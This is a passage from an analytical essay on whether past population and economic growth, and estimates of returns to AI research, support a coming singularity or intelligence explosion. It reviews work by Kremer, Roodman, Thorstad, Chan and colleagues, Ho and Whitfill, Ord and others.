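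The growth rate fell below the curve much earlier. In 1968, the formula required growth of 1.7% a year and the population grew by 2.1%. By the mid-1980s, the formula required 2.4% and the population grew by about 1.8%. The two rates must have crossed in the 1970s, but by then the population had built up a lead that took about twenty years of slower growth to erase. Umpleby lists a 1975 article in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and the 1987 follow-up, which correctly found the population still ahead of schedule, although its growth rate had already fallen behind. The growth rate is a better test of a hyperbola than the total, because the total can stay close to the curve for decades after the pattern has broken.

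### Why people stopped following the formula

Ignoring migration, a population's growth rate is its birth rate minus its death rate. Up to the 1960s, the acceleration came mostly from a falling death rate. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that medicine, hygiene and better food supplies let more children survive, and that families weren't choosing to have more babies. The death rate can't fall below zero, so this source of acceleration had to run out. Once parents could expect their children to live, they had fewer of them, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities. Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition.

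Fertility is still falling. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* puts it at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, and projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% chance that the population will peak this century, up from an estimate of around 30% a decade earlier.

*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the formula's failure to its lack of a resource limit. But births fell while food per person was rising, and they generally fell first in richer countries. Population stopped following the hyperbolic curve without hitting the kind of ceiling a logistic curve assumes. Kremer's fuller model fits better because in it rising incomes lead people to have fewer children. Income can't be the whole explanation, since fertility also fell steeply in countries that were still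 poor, such as Bangladesh.

People still produce ideas, but because births have fallen, those ideas no longer lead to more people. This breaks Kremer's loop, so the population record no longer gives a reason to expect a singularity.

The 1960 authors wanted society to halve the birth rate. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern says they toyed with a "people-stat" to hold the population at a chosen level, but did not make clear whether it would work through birth control or coercion. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Some governments used coercion, most notably China's, but birth rates also fell in many countries that never tried it.

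In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) checked the curve against data up to 2023 by plotting 1 divided by the population. On this plot, a hyperbola with p = 2 is a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. The points for 1800 to 2000 lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, and later points bend away from it. Yakovenko therefore predicts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062.

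The early peak comes from the formula he chose, which has to turn down at the date where the hyperbola would have become infinite. Growing by about 70 million people a year, the population should have passed his maximum around the end of 2025. He also suggests that growth slowed because a population can't change much faster than a human lifetime. But the growth rate in his fit never exceeds 1.6% a year, and the world grew faster than that in the 1960s.

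### One long curve or a few jumps

Yakovenko's plot has an earlier break around 1700. Before then, the population followed a slower curve that would have become infinite in 3130. The speed of growth then roughly quadrupled, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The 1960 paper claimed that Elizabeth I could have calculated the date of doomsday to within 110 years. But if Yakovenko is right about the break, her date would have been eleven centuries too late, even with perfect records.

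Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, examined whether growth rates rose in step with the size of the economy until the twentieth century. He argued that the records are too poor to distinguish steady hyperbolic growth from a few separate jumps in the growth rate. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's current population differed by up to 15%, and for most of the world the figures for 1500 to 1800 are guesses.

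Garfinkel tried fitting the equation

growth rate of P = aP^b

to population figures up to 1700. Here b is p − 1, so b = 0 means exponential growth. His 95% range, or something close to it, ran from −0.2 to 0.5, which puts p between 0.8 and 1.5. The range includes plain exponential growth but leaves out Kremer's p = 2. Garfinkel gives this result little weight too, because it depends on the same poor data.

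He finds jumps plausible because foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to have grown for different reasons. Farmers could accumulate land and draught animals, which mobile foragers could not. Industrial societies added fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. The surge between 1500 and 1800 may also owe a lot to a one-off event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas. DeLong (2013) goes further in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, saying that the singularity already happened during the long nineteenth century.

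The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the smoother view in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. He argued that if output grew fivefold between the time of Christ and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. The population grew perhaps 50-fold in that time, so growth must have sped up. But Christiano acknowledged that this depends heavily on the estimate for the time of Christ. If output only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth over the earlier period, and the record looks much closer to steady growth.

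Christiano also doubted that so many differences between farming and industrial societies would have appeared at once. If they appeared at different times, growth would have sped up gradually. Garfinkel replied that one change may have set off the others. The economic historian Robert Allen, for example, argues that trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal powered them.

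Roodman, whose model of world output gave a range of explosion dates, argued that Garfinkel should have focused on whether p is above 1, since Kremer's p = 2 is only one such case. Roodman's estimate of p, based on output since 10,000 BC, is about 1.55. That is just outside Garfinkel's range, and it uses data from the industrial era, so much of the evidence for acceleration seems to come from the last three centuries.

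Roodman accepted that growth may have come in jumps. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it actually was. He argued that jumps needn't rule out a singularity, because Hanson's series of jumps also leads to extremely fast growth. But a series of jumps gives no reliable date, because the next acceleration may require something as new as farming or steam power once were, which nobody can date by extending a curve.

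Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with accelerating growth. Christiano similarly thought history supported "maybe, maybe not" on whether growth would accelerate again, which is still far from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

### Half a century of slow growth

Roodman's model has only one variable, the size of the economy. Growth since about 1970 has been slower than the model predicts, and the model can explain this only as a long run of bad luck.

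The size of the gap is easy to estimate if we ignore the random shocks. On a hyperbola,

growth rate = 1 / ((p − 1) × years left)

The model's median date for a singularity is 2047. With that date and p = 1.55, world output should have grown by 6.5% in 2019, but it was growing at about 3%.

Roodman gave Garfinkel a good test for a wrong model, which is whether its errors tend to fall on the same side for long periods. By that test, decades of growth below the forecast count against Roodman's own model. He gives significant weight to the possibility that all the accelerations are in the past. He also points out that even a small chance of hyperbolic growth makes the expected value of future output infinite. Since output can't become infinite, this is a reason to take an unlikely explosion seriously, but it doesn't make one more likely.

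### How a list can make its own straight line

The lists of turning points cover a much longer period, but the way people compile them can by itself produce the straight line in Kurzweil's chart of the gaps between events. Suppose a compiler picks five events from every factor of ten in time, such as five between 10 million and 1 million years ago and five between 1,000 and 100 years ago. If the events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each is 1.58 times as old as the next, and the gap after each event is 37% of its age.

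An event a million years ago is then followed by a gap of about 370,000 years, and an event 1,000 years ago by a gap of about 370 years. These points form a straight line when both axes use logarithmic scales. The compiler would get the same line whatever the true speed of change.

People who draw up lists have good reasons to choose events in roughly this way, because recent history is better recorded and matters more to readers. They also decide what counts as one event, so they can list farming, which took thousands of years to spread, as a single event and the telephone and radio as two. Splitting farming into irrigation, ploughs and draught animals would shorten the gaps between early events. Catalogues of volcanic eruptions also contain far more eruptions per century for recent times, mainly because more people were around to record them.

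Kurzweil answered the charge of selective listing by combining fifteen lists from different sources, which showed the same trend. This makes it less likely that the trend comes from one author choosing events to suit a theory. But it doesn't remove any bias the authors share, such as one that comes from looking back from roughly the same time.

Comparing lists from different centuries would be a better test. If history is accelerating towards a fixed date, compilers in 1700 and 2000 should both find that date. If recent events crowd the lists because they are better remembered and recorded, each compiler should find a date close to their own lifetime. Panov, writing in the early 2000s, got 2004. Henry Adams, who used phases of thought instead of a list of events, wrote in 1909 and got 1921. Hawkins's date of 2053 was seventy years away when he published it, so it fits this pattern less well.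 Three cases prove little, but Panov's and Adams's dates look more like the effect of memory and record-keeping.

Some of the acceleration must be real, because gaps in the early record can't explain all of it. The fossil record shows that life remained microscopic for well over a billion years, so the lists can't be missing developments like cities or printing presses from that period. The lists are good evidence that human culture changes faster than biological evolution, but they can't support a precise curve or the date at which it ends.

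### Nordhaus looks for early signs

Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) tests whether the economy is near a singularity. The tests depend on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. An input that gets cheaper takes a growing share of income when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1, its share shrinks and the scarcer inputs hold back growth.

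For example, suppose the amount of computing grows by 20% a year and all other inputs by 1%, and computing starts with 5% of income.

| Year | Computing's share, σ = 2 | Output growth, σ = 2 | Computing's share, σ = 0.5 | Output growth, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.0% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 12% | 3.3% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 26% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 40 | 70% | 14.3% | almost 0% | 1.0% |

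With σ = 2, growth climbs towards 20% a year. It can go higher if people spend part of the extra output on more computing.

One of Nordhaus's tests is whether information goods take a growing share of consumer spending as they get cheaper, as they should if consumers readily switch to them. Spending has instead tended to shift towards services such as health care and education, whose prices have risen. This is evidence against a singularity driven by consumer demand.

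The tests on production gave mixed results. If machines can easily replace workers, capital should receive a rising share of income, and information technology should make up a rising share of capital. Nordhaus found that both shares had risen somewhat. But capital's share of income can also rise because companies gain market power or land becomes more expensive, so that test is weak.

Productivity and wages should also grow faster and faster, but in the data Nordhaus used they did not. He concluded that the singularity was not near. The productivity result is the hardest for believers in an imminent singularity to explain, but productivity may respond late. In the example with σ = 2, computing's share more than doubles in the first ten years, while growth rises by only 1.3 percentage points. His data also predate the wide use of language models, so the tests on income shares are worth repeating.

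### How soon new data could decide

World output could still return to hyperbolic growth if machines take over inventing. If that growth restarted now along a curve with p = 1.55, from the present rate of 3% a year, it would average about 3.3% a year in the first decade, 4% in the second and 5.1% in the third.

Recessions and recoveries easily move yearly growth 1.5 percentage points away from its average, which leaves a ten-year average uncertain by about half a point. The second decade would therefore be hard to tell apart from the first, and only the third would stand out. Economists might have to wait until the 2050s to be confident that growth was hyperbolic again, and the curve would reach infinity around 2087.

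Data can rule out an early singularity much sooner. For a singularity in 2047, the same formula requires growth of 11% in 2030, 15% in 2035 and 26% in 2040. As far as anyone knows, the world economy has never grown by even 10% in a year. A singularity in 2047 will look very unlikely if growth is still near 3% in 2030. A believer could then refit the model and get a later date, as would happen with Roodman's model after any period of slow growth. The model's record of forecasting growth is therefore a fairer test than any single date.

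If automated AI research restarts the loop, the first signs should appear in the research itself. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer would need to see to tell a rising rate of discovery from a constant one. If p = 1.39, software quality initially doubles about every four and a half months, and each improvement makes the software 10% better, their formula gives about 29 improvements for a 5% chance of error in either direction. These would take about 11 months to arrive, and the explosion in the model would come after about 17 months.

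If each improvement adds only 1%, the observer needs about 129 of them but can decide in under seven months. Both figures are for an observer who knows the initial rate of discovery and sees every improvement as soon as it happens. People outside the AI companies see mostly finished products, so they would probably need longer.

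## Do better researchers outpace harder problems?

As AI systems take over AI research, the researchers would become better and more numerous, but the problems left for them would become harder, because they would solve the easy ones first. Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends largely on which change is faster.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Economists have measured how quickly problems get harder in many fields. The best-known study is Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, ranks among the most influential papers on the economics of innovation in the last decade. It treats growth as the product of two numbers:

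growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If the number of researchers rises and growth doesn't, each researcher must be contributing less. Bloom and colleagues looked for this pattern in separate industries, products and firms. An economy-wide count of researchers would be harder to interpret, since it could rise just because researchers had spread across more kinds of product. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker.

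Computer chips are their clearest example. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. There were 21 or 22 doublings in that period, so each one took on average about 14% more researchers than the one before.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) collects figures from other studies that found similar declines in farming and medicine. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% after inflation, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so each dollar of research bought about half as much yield growth. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. Stricter rules for clinical trials probably explain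 part of the decline in medicine, but they can't explain the declines for chips or crops.

AI research has also used up some easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data. Each was a large improvement that researchers could make only once.

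### Thorstad and the burden of proof

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish caught live near the surface and bite at anything, but the ones left are deeper and more cautious, so each catch takes longer. Research productivity falls with every discovery, so the decline compounds. A machine that has improved itself ten times has to find its next improvement among those the first ten rounds missed.

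For the sake of argument, he accepts that machines might approach human intelligence and that "general intelligence" is meaningful, but he rejects the assumed growth rate. He points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which is why most defenders of an intelligence explosion assume faster growth. In Bostrom's version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

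Thorstad thinks a claim this strong starts out improbable, so its defenders need strong evidence. Showing that such growth is physically possible, or that nothing rules it out, isn't enough. The growth would also have to last, and he cites the failure of the 1960 population formula as a warning. He concludes that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has met the burden of proof.

That seems a fair verdict on the older literature. Good offered no measurements, and Solomonoff and Chalmers more or less assumed the steady returns that Thorstad wants them to prove.

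But falling research productivity doesn't show that self-improvement would stall. Thorstad says that his claim is about how much progress a fixed amount of research produces, and that it is compatible with AI systems having advantages over human researchers. In a self-improvement loop, the amount of research isn't fixed. Suppose each doubling takes 14% more work than the last, as with chips, but also doubles the workforce. Each doubling then takes only 57% as long as the last. The chip industry didn't speed up this way because denser chips didn't add to its research workforce, so companies had to hire more people.

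Research capacity and the difficulty of the problems therefore both compound. When the workforce doubles each time, the loop slows down only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last.

### When growth speeds up

Chan and colleagues put both effects into one equation, of a kind that economists call an idea production function:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour, adjusted for how good the researchers are. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

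growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they often duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same, the growth rate halves every time software quality doubles.

As long as people do the research, E depends on how many of them companies hire. Once AI systems do all of it, E depends on A. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, a doubling of A doubles E, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

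growth rate of A = k^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The returns to research effort are defined as

r = λ/β

so progress accelerates when r is above 1. At exactly 1 the two effects cancel and growth is exponential.

Ord uses r for a different quantity, the growth exponent called p here. In this model p = 1 + λ − β, so p and r pass 1 together but otherwise usually differ. For example, λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 give r = 1.4 but p = 1.2. Anyone who mistakes an estimate of Chan and colleagues' r for Ord's r could get the speed of the explosion badly wrong.

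Progress continues when r is below 1, but it slows. Suppose software quality now doubles every 4.5 months, with λ = 0.8 and β = 1. Each doubling then takes about 15% longer than the last. Nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement, take a little over six years, compared with about three years and five months at a constant pace.

### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

In their worked example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39 and λ − β equal to 0.39. They start from the 4.5-month doubling time, an estimate of how fast better software is currently reducing the computing power needed to train a model. They assume that AI systems do all the research and that nothing else holds it back.

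Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long:

| Doublings completed | Software quality | Months elapsed | Pace compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 12.6 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 15.2 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 256 | 16.8 | 8.7 |
| 9 | 512 | 17.3 | 11.4 |

Progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 8.5 doublings, or roughly 17 months. AI developers would then make as much progress in about five weeks as they now make in a year.

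If the table continued forever, quality would become infinite after 19 months. Li and colleagues give a shorter time, 17 months, because they match only the initial growth rate to a 4.5-month doubling time, so growth also speeds up during the first doubling. Neither number is a forecast. Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI reaches computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how far away those limits are.

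Reaching the tenfold pace requires r to stay near 1.39 while software improves by a factor of about 370. Thorstad's warning about sustained growth applies most strongly here, because researchers can estimate r only from the past, and it could drop below 1 after the first tenfold improvement.

The year and a half also depends on more than r, the ratio of λ to β, because the speed-up from each doubling depends on the difference between them. Halving both exponents leaves r at 1.39 but cuts the difference to 0.195, and reaching the tenfold pace then takes about 32 months. Smaller exponents are worth considering because λ = 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas in most research extra people get in each other's way at least a little.

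On the other hand, the example starts from today's pace. Progress would presumably jump at the start if a company replaced thousands of human researchers with millions of equally good automated ones.

### How anyone can estimate r

The two exponents come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), published by the research group Epoch AI. Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates for three areas of AI research: computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error).

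Estimating r doesn't require knowing λ and β separately. If software has improved at a steady percentage rate, E^λ must have grown exactly as fast as A^β, and therefore

r = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research effort

In other words, r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. By the same measure, r was about 5 for chips, because their density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times. Chips are Thorstad's main example of declining research productivity, yet their returns by this measure are very high. The comparison somewhat favours chips, because Bloom and colleagues base their figure for research effort on total spending, including equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues count only labour, which gives a lower r.

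For AI software, Ho and Whitfill measured quality by how little computing power a model needs to reach a given level of performance. If this year's models need a third as much computing power to match last year's, software quality has tripled. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each area. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

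These estimates are very uncertain. For language models, the true value should lie between 1.07 and 3.21 with 90% probability. The ranges for the other two areas are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both allow for progress that slows down after full automation.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a similar conclusion earlier in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), arguing from estimates of past algorithmic progress that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. This is only weak confirmation, because Ho and Whitfill's method of counting papers also comes from that earlier line of work. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, so the literature has fewer independent sources than the number of papers suggests.

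Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of research effort, using OpenAI data from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model software in general improved about threefold a year. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research costs. If staff get the remaining third, r is about 0.96.

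Language models are well above the threshold by one measure of research effort and just below it by another. The second calculation attributes progress to OpenAI's inputs even though some of it came from elsewhere. Its r is therefore probably too low, but nobody knows by how much.

### Why the estimates are weak

**There is very little data.** Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each area, with no year-by-year series, so they had to assume that progress had been steady. They doubt that the evidence for this assumption is strong, since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress.

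One average rate also isn't enough to estimate λ and β separately. Ho and Whitfill consider values of λ above 1 unrealistic and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either exponent. The ratio may be enough to decide whether progress accelerates, but the year and a half in the worked example also depends on the difference between λ and β.

Counts of papers are a poor measure of effort too. Language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network. Researchers first developed these for computer vision, so counting only papers about language omits that work, while counting every vision paper would include much research that never helped language models. The effect on r depends on how fast the omitted research grew. If academic research grew more slowly than research at companies, adding it to the OpenAI calculation would lower the growth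 of effort and raise r.

Companies hired more researchers, bought more chips and improved their software at the same time, so it is hard to tell from the record which of these caused the improvement. Some ideas also help much only with a lot of computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. If growing computing power made past software gains possible, estimates of r are too high for a loop that has to run on a fixed stock of chips.

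The correction could be large enough to change the answer. In one simple version of the model, where labour can partly replace computing power, Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value, putting them all below 1. Researchers dispute whether that version is right, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite results on the question from two models.

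**Estimates use efficiency as a proxy for intelligence.** The step E = kA is exact if software improves only by needing less compute to run, because the same chips can then run proportionally more researchers. But existing estimates of r use training efficiency, and more efficient training produces smarter systems rather than more copies. Chan and colleagues therefore have to assume that research labour grows in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

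The model could be wrong in either direction. If one exceptional researcher can find what millions of competent ones miss, smarter systems are worth more than it allows. But if intelligence has grown more slowly than efficiency, the past record overstates the returns that matter. As Ho and Whitfill point out, even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have little effect on the world.

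*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the two kinds of progress separately. Efficiency lets a company run more automated research, and capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the long run, the slower of the two limits how fast research capacity grows, so r = 1.39 may not be enough for progress to keep accelerating. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, λ and β, each doubling of software quality has to raise research capacity by at least 65% to sustain the acceleration. If it raised capacity by only 50%, progress would slow down.

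**Economists developed the equation for inputs and outputs that grow by a few per cent a year.** With λ = 1.40, it implies that a company with a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast. That is implausible, because some discoveries have to wait for others and experiments take time to run. This problem matters more for how quickly change would happen than for whether r is above 1.

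Other omissions probably push the estimates down by understating how much progress the research has produced. Most estimates cover only the main stage of training and leave out later improvements, such as further training on particular skills or software that helps a model use tools. These improvements are now a large part of AI development.

I would not put much weight on most central estimates of r being above 1. The estimates do show that Thorstad's evidence of diminishing returns isn't enough to rule out an explosion. But his demand for strong positive evidence is still justified, because a reasonable change in how researchers count effort or computing power moves r across that threshold.

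### Experiments that could narrow the range

More statistical work on the same records probably won't help much, and Ho and Whitfill argue for experiments instead. In one experiment they propose, a company would give groups of its researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measure how much each group improves an algorithm. Because the amounts are random, the company could attribute differences between the groups to computing power rather than to better staff or easier projects.

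A similar experiment could measure λ. A company could give some teams ten times as many AI agents as others, while giving every team the same problem and the same computing power for experiments. If the larger teams made progress five times as fast, λ would be about 0.7. If they made progress only twice as fast, λ would be about 0.3, and r could exceed 1 only if β were below 0.3.

To measure β, the company could repeat the work later with the same research effort but better starting software. If the software's quality had tripled and the monthly percentage gain had fallen to a third, β would be 1. The company would have to use the same agents both times, or the result would mix the effect of harder problems with the effect of better researchers.

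Ho and Whitfill also want controlled tests of how much progress comes from better data, since historical comparisons of published models can't hold the data fixed while the algorithm changes. If most progress comes from better data, they would think an intelligence explosion less likely. That result wouldn't rule one out, because AI systems can improve data too, for instance by filtering it and checking answers.

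Companies could narrow the range without any experiments by reporting how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues want them to. Outsiders now have to guess these shares. Ho and Whitfill put the share that OpenAI spends on computing power at 59%, based on a 2024 budget for salaries and research computing. Their estimate rises to about 75% when they count only research staff and include stock given to employees and a broader set of research costs.

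The hardest thing to test is whether improvements found in small experiments still work in the largest training runs. Each full test needs a run of that size, so only a few companies can afford one, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

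## Can the improvement loop keep getting faster?

Returns to research effort (r) above 1 don't guarantee that the loop keeps accelerating. The equation behind r treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain in software went straight back into research. It also leaves out computing power, data and any work that only people can do, all of which could slow the loop.

### Improvement comes in rounds

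An AI company has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before the system can help find the next improvement. Ord compares this with the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because it has to cross the gap each time. Those steps are short enough to ignore, but in AI research each step can take months or years.

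If each round of improvement takes a fixed time, A never becomes infinite, however large the gains. For example, if p = 2, k = 1 per year and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite after exactly one year in the continuous equation. If the gain of A² arrives only once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3.3 million in the fifth year. After ten years it has 209 digits.

Ord proves that a finite-time singularity needs two things. Write T for the generation time of each round and ΔA for the gain it brings:

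T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... must add up to a finite total

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ... must grow without limit

If the rounds stay too long, larger gains can't make up for it. In the table below, A starts at 1 and doubles every round, so the columns differ only in how long the rounds take.

| Years elapsed | Every round takes a year | Each round takes half as long as the last | Rounds halve, but never below a month |
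|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.99 | 2 | 128 | 32 |
| 2 | 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 3 | 8 | no value | 131,072 |

Growth without a singularity can be more dramatic than growth with one. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A passes 10^600 in just over two years, but it never becomes infinite because the rounds don't shorten fast enough. In another example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This process reaches a singularity after about 101 years, but one second before that, A is only about 2,200. People living through either process would care much more about how fast A grew than about whether it reached a singularity.

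### How short a round can get

Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. Improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, takes months. An AI agent can take only seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An agent that kept rewriting its scaffold but not its model would probably soon run out of improvements.

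If rounds do have a minimum length, Ord thinks an explosion might go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises. This is the super-exponential stretch.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. If each still brings the same percentage gain, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
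4. Capability approaches a ceiling and the curve flattens.

The last column of the table shows the second and third phases. Once the length of a round settles at one month, A grows 4,096-fold a year, so growth can still be very fast after it returns to being exponential. The third phase would be slower if each round brought a smaller percentage gain than the last.

Training runs are the most obvious limit on how short each cycle of the loop can be, since the largest can take three months or more. In the worked example from Chan and colleagues, progress eventually reaches ten times today's pace, with software improving about a hundredfold every three months. To keep up that pace with three-month training runs, each new model would have to use software about a hundred times better than the last.

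Companies have some ways around this besides improving a model after its main training. More efficient methods let them reach a given level of ability with less training. They could also start a new run before the last one finishes, but they would need more chips and would still learn from each run only as it progressed. Ord expects training times to fall until they reach some limit.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

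If software alone drives the loop, the number of automated researchers could grow rapidly while the computing power for experiments barely changes. Whitfill and Wu studied whether extra research labour can make up for the limited number of experiments.

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between research labour and computing power. Suppose both start at 1 with equal weight, and only the number of researchers grows:

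| Researchers | Research effort, σ = 2 | Research effort, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,500 | 2.00 |

With σ above 1, more thinking can replace experiments, and the usual condition for an explosion applies, which is that r is above 1. With σ below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, so progress could accelerate without limit only if ideas got easier to find over time. But then a constant number of human researchers would also eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

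One estimate of σ uses 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more strongly companies responded by buying computing power instead of hiring people, the higher σ must be. The result was 2.58, which means companies can substitute computing power and researchers for each other quite easily.

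Their second version assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a big one. It therefore counts how many experiments of nearly full size a company can afford. Training runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, but companies still spent a rising share of their research budgets on computing, which suggests they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments grows too. Better algorithms don't remove this limit, because they make the experiments and the full training runs more efficient in the same proportion.

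Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu applied a figure for OpenAI's 2024 split of computing between research and training to every company and year. In the second version, this makes the number of full-size experiments constant by assumption. It also puts nearly the same quantity on both sides of the regression, so the close fit is partly automatic. The first version uses better data, but its result changed when the size of training runs was added to the regression, which shouldn't have happened if the version were right.

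The disagreement is therefore about how well small experiments predict what works in large models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales. But a single improvement in this skill wouldn't be enough. A company that learned to trust experiments a thousandth of full size could run a thousand times as many, but would then face the same limit again. To keep getting past that limit, AI systems would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

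Chips also have to run the automated researchers and train the next model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats each of these needs as a separate possible bottleneck. With a fixed stock of chips, a company that runs more researchers has less computing power for everything else. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* considers only whether AI labour can replace human labour, so a loop could meet that paper's conditions and still stall for lack of chips.

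### Running out of things to learn from

Language models have learned mostly from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of this text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Companies also pay experts to write demonstrations, but people may not be able to write useful ones for systems that outperform them.

Training on problems whose answers a computer can check avoids both shortages. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an agent can change training code, run it and measure the result. Small changes are quick to check, though finding out whether they help the largest models may still take a full training run.

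A shortage of data might hold back the improvement loop less than it limits what the resulting systems can do in other fields. Ord lists training data among the possible ceilings on an intelligence explosion, partly because a lot of useful knowledge is hard to put into words. He also thinks performance may level off in work that has no reliable automatic way to score results.

### The tasks that stay human

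Economists who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth often point to tasks that machines can't do. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), because the scarcest one limits the output of the whole economy. In their model, σ is again below 1, but here it is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

Suppose production takes ten equally important tasks and σ is 0.5. If machines become infinitely productive at five of them, output only doubles. If they become infinitely productive at nine, output rises tenfold. Most of the gain from automation therefore comes from the last few tasks to be automated. Workers who used to do the automated tasks can move to the remaining ones, which raises the limit on output but doesn't remove it.

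Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American companies had automated no new tasks after 1950, but had still used ever-better machines for the old ones, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Growth came mainly from using machines for more kinds of work. They dated the automation of each task by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic", and they describe their numbers as preliminary.

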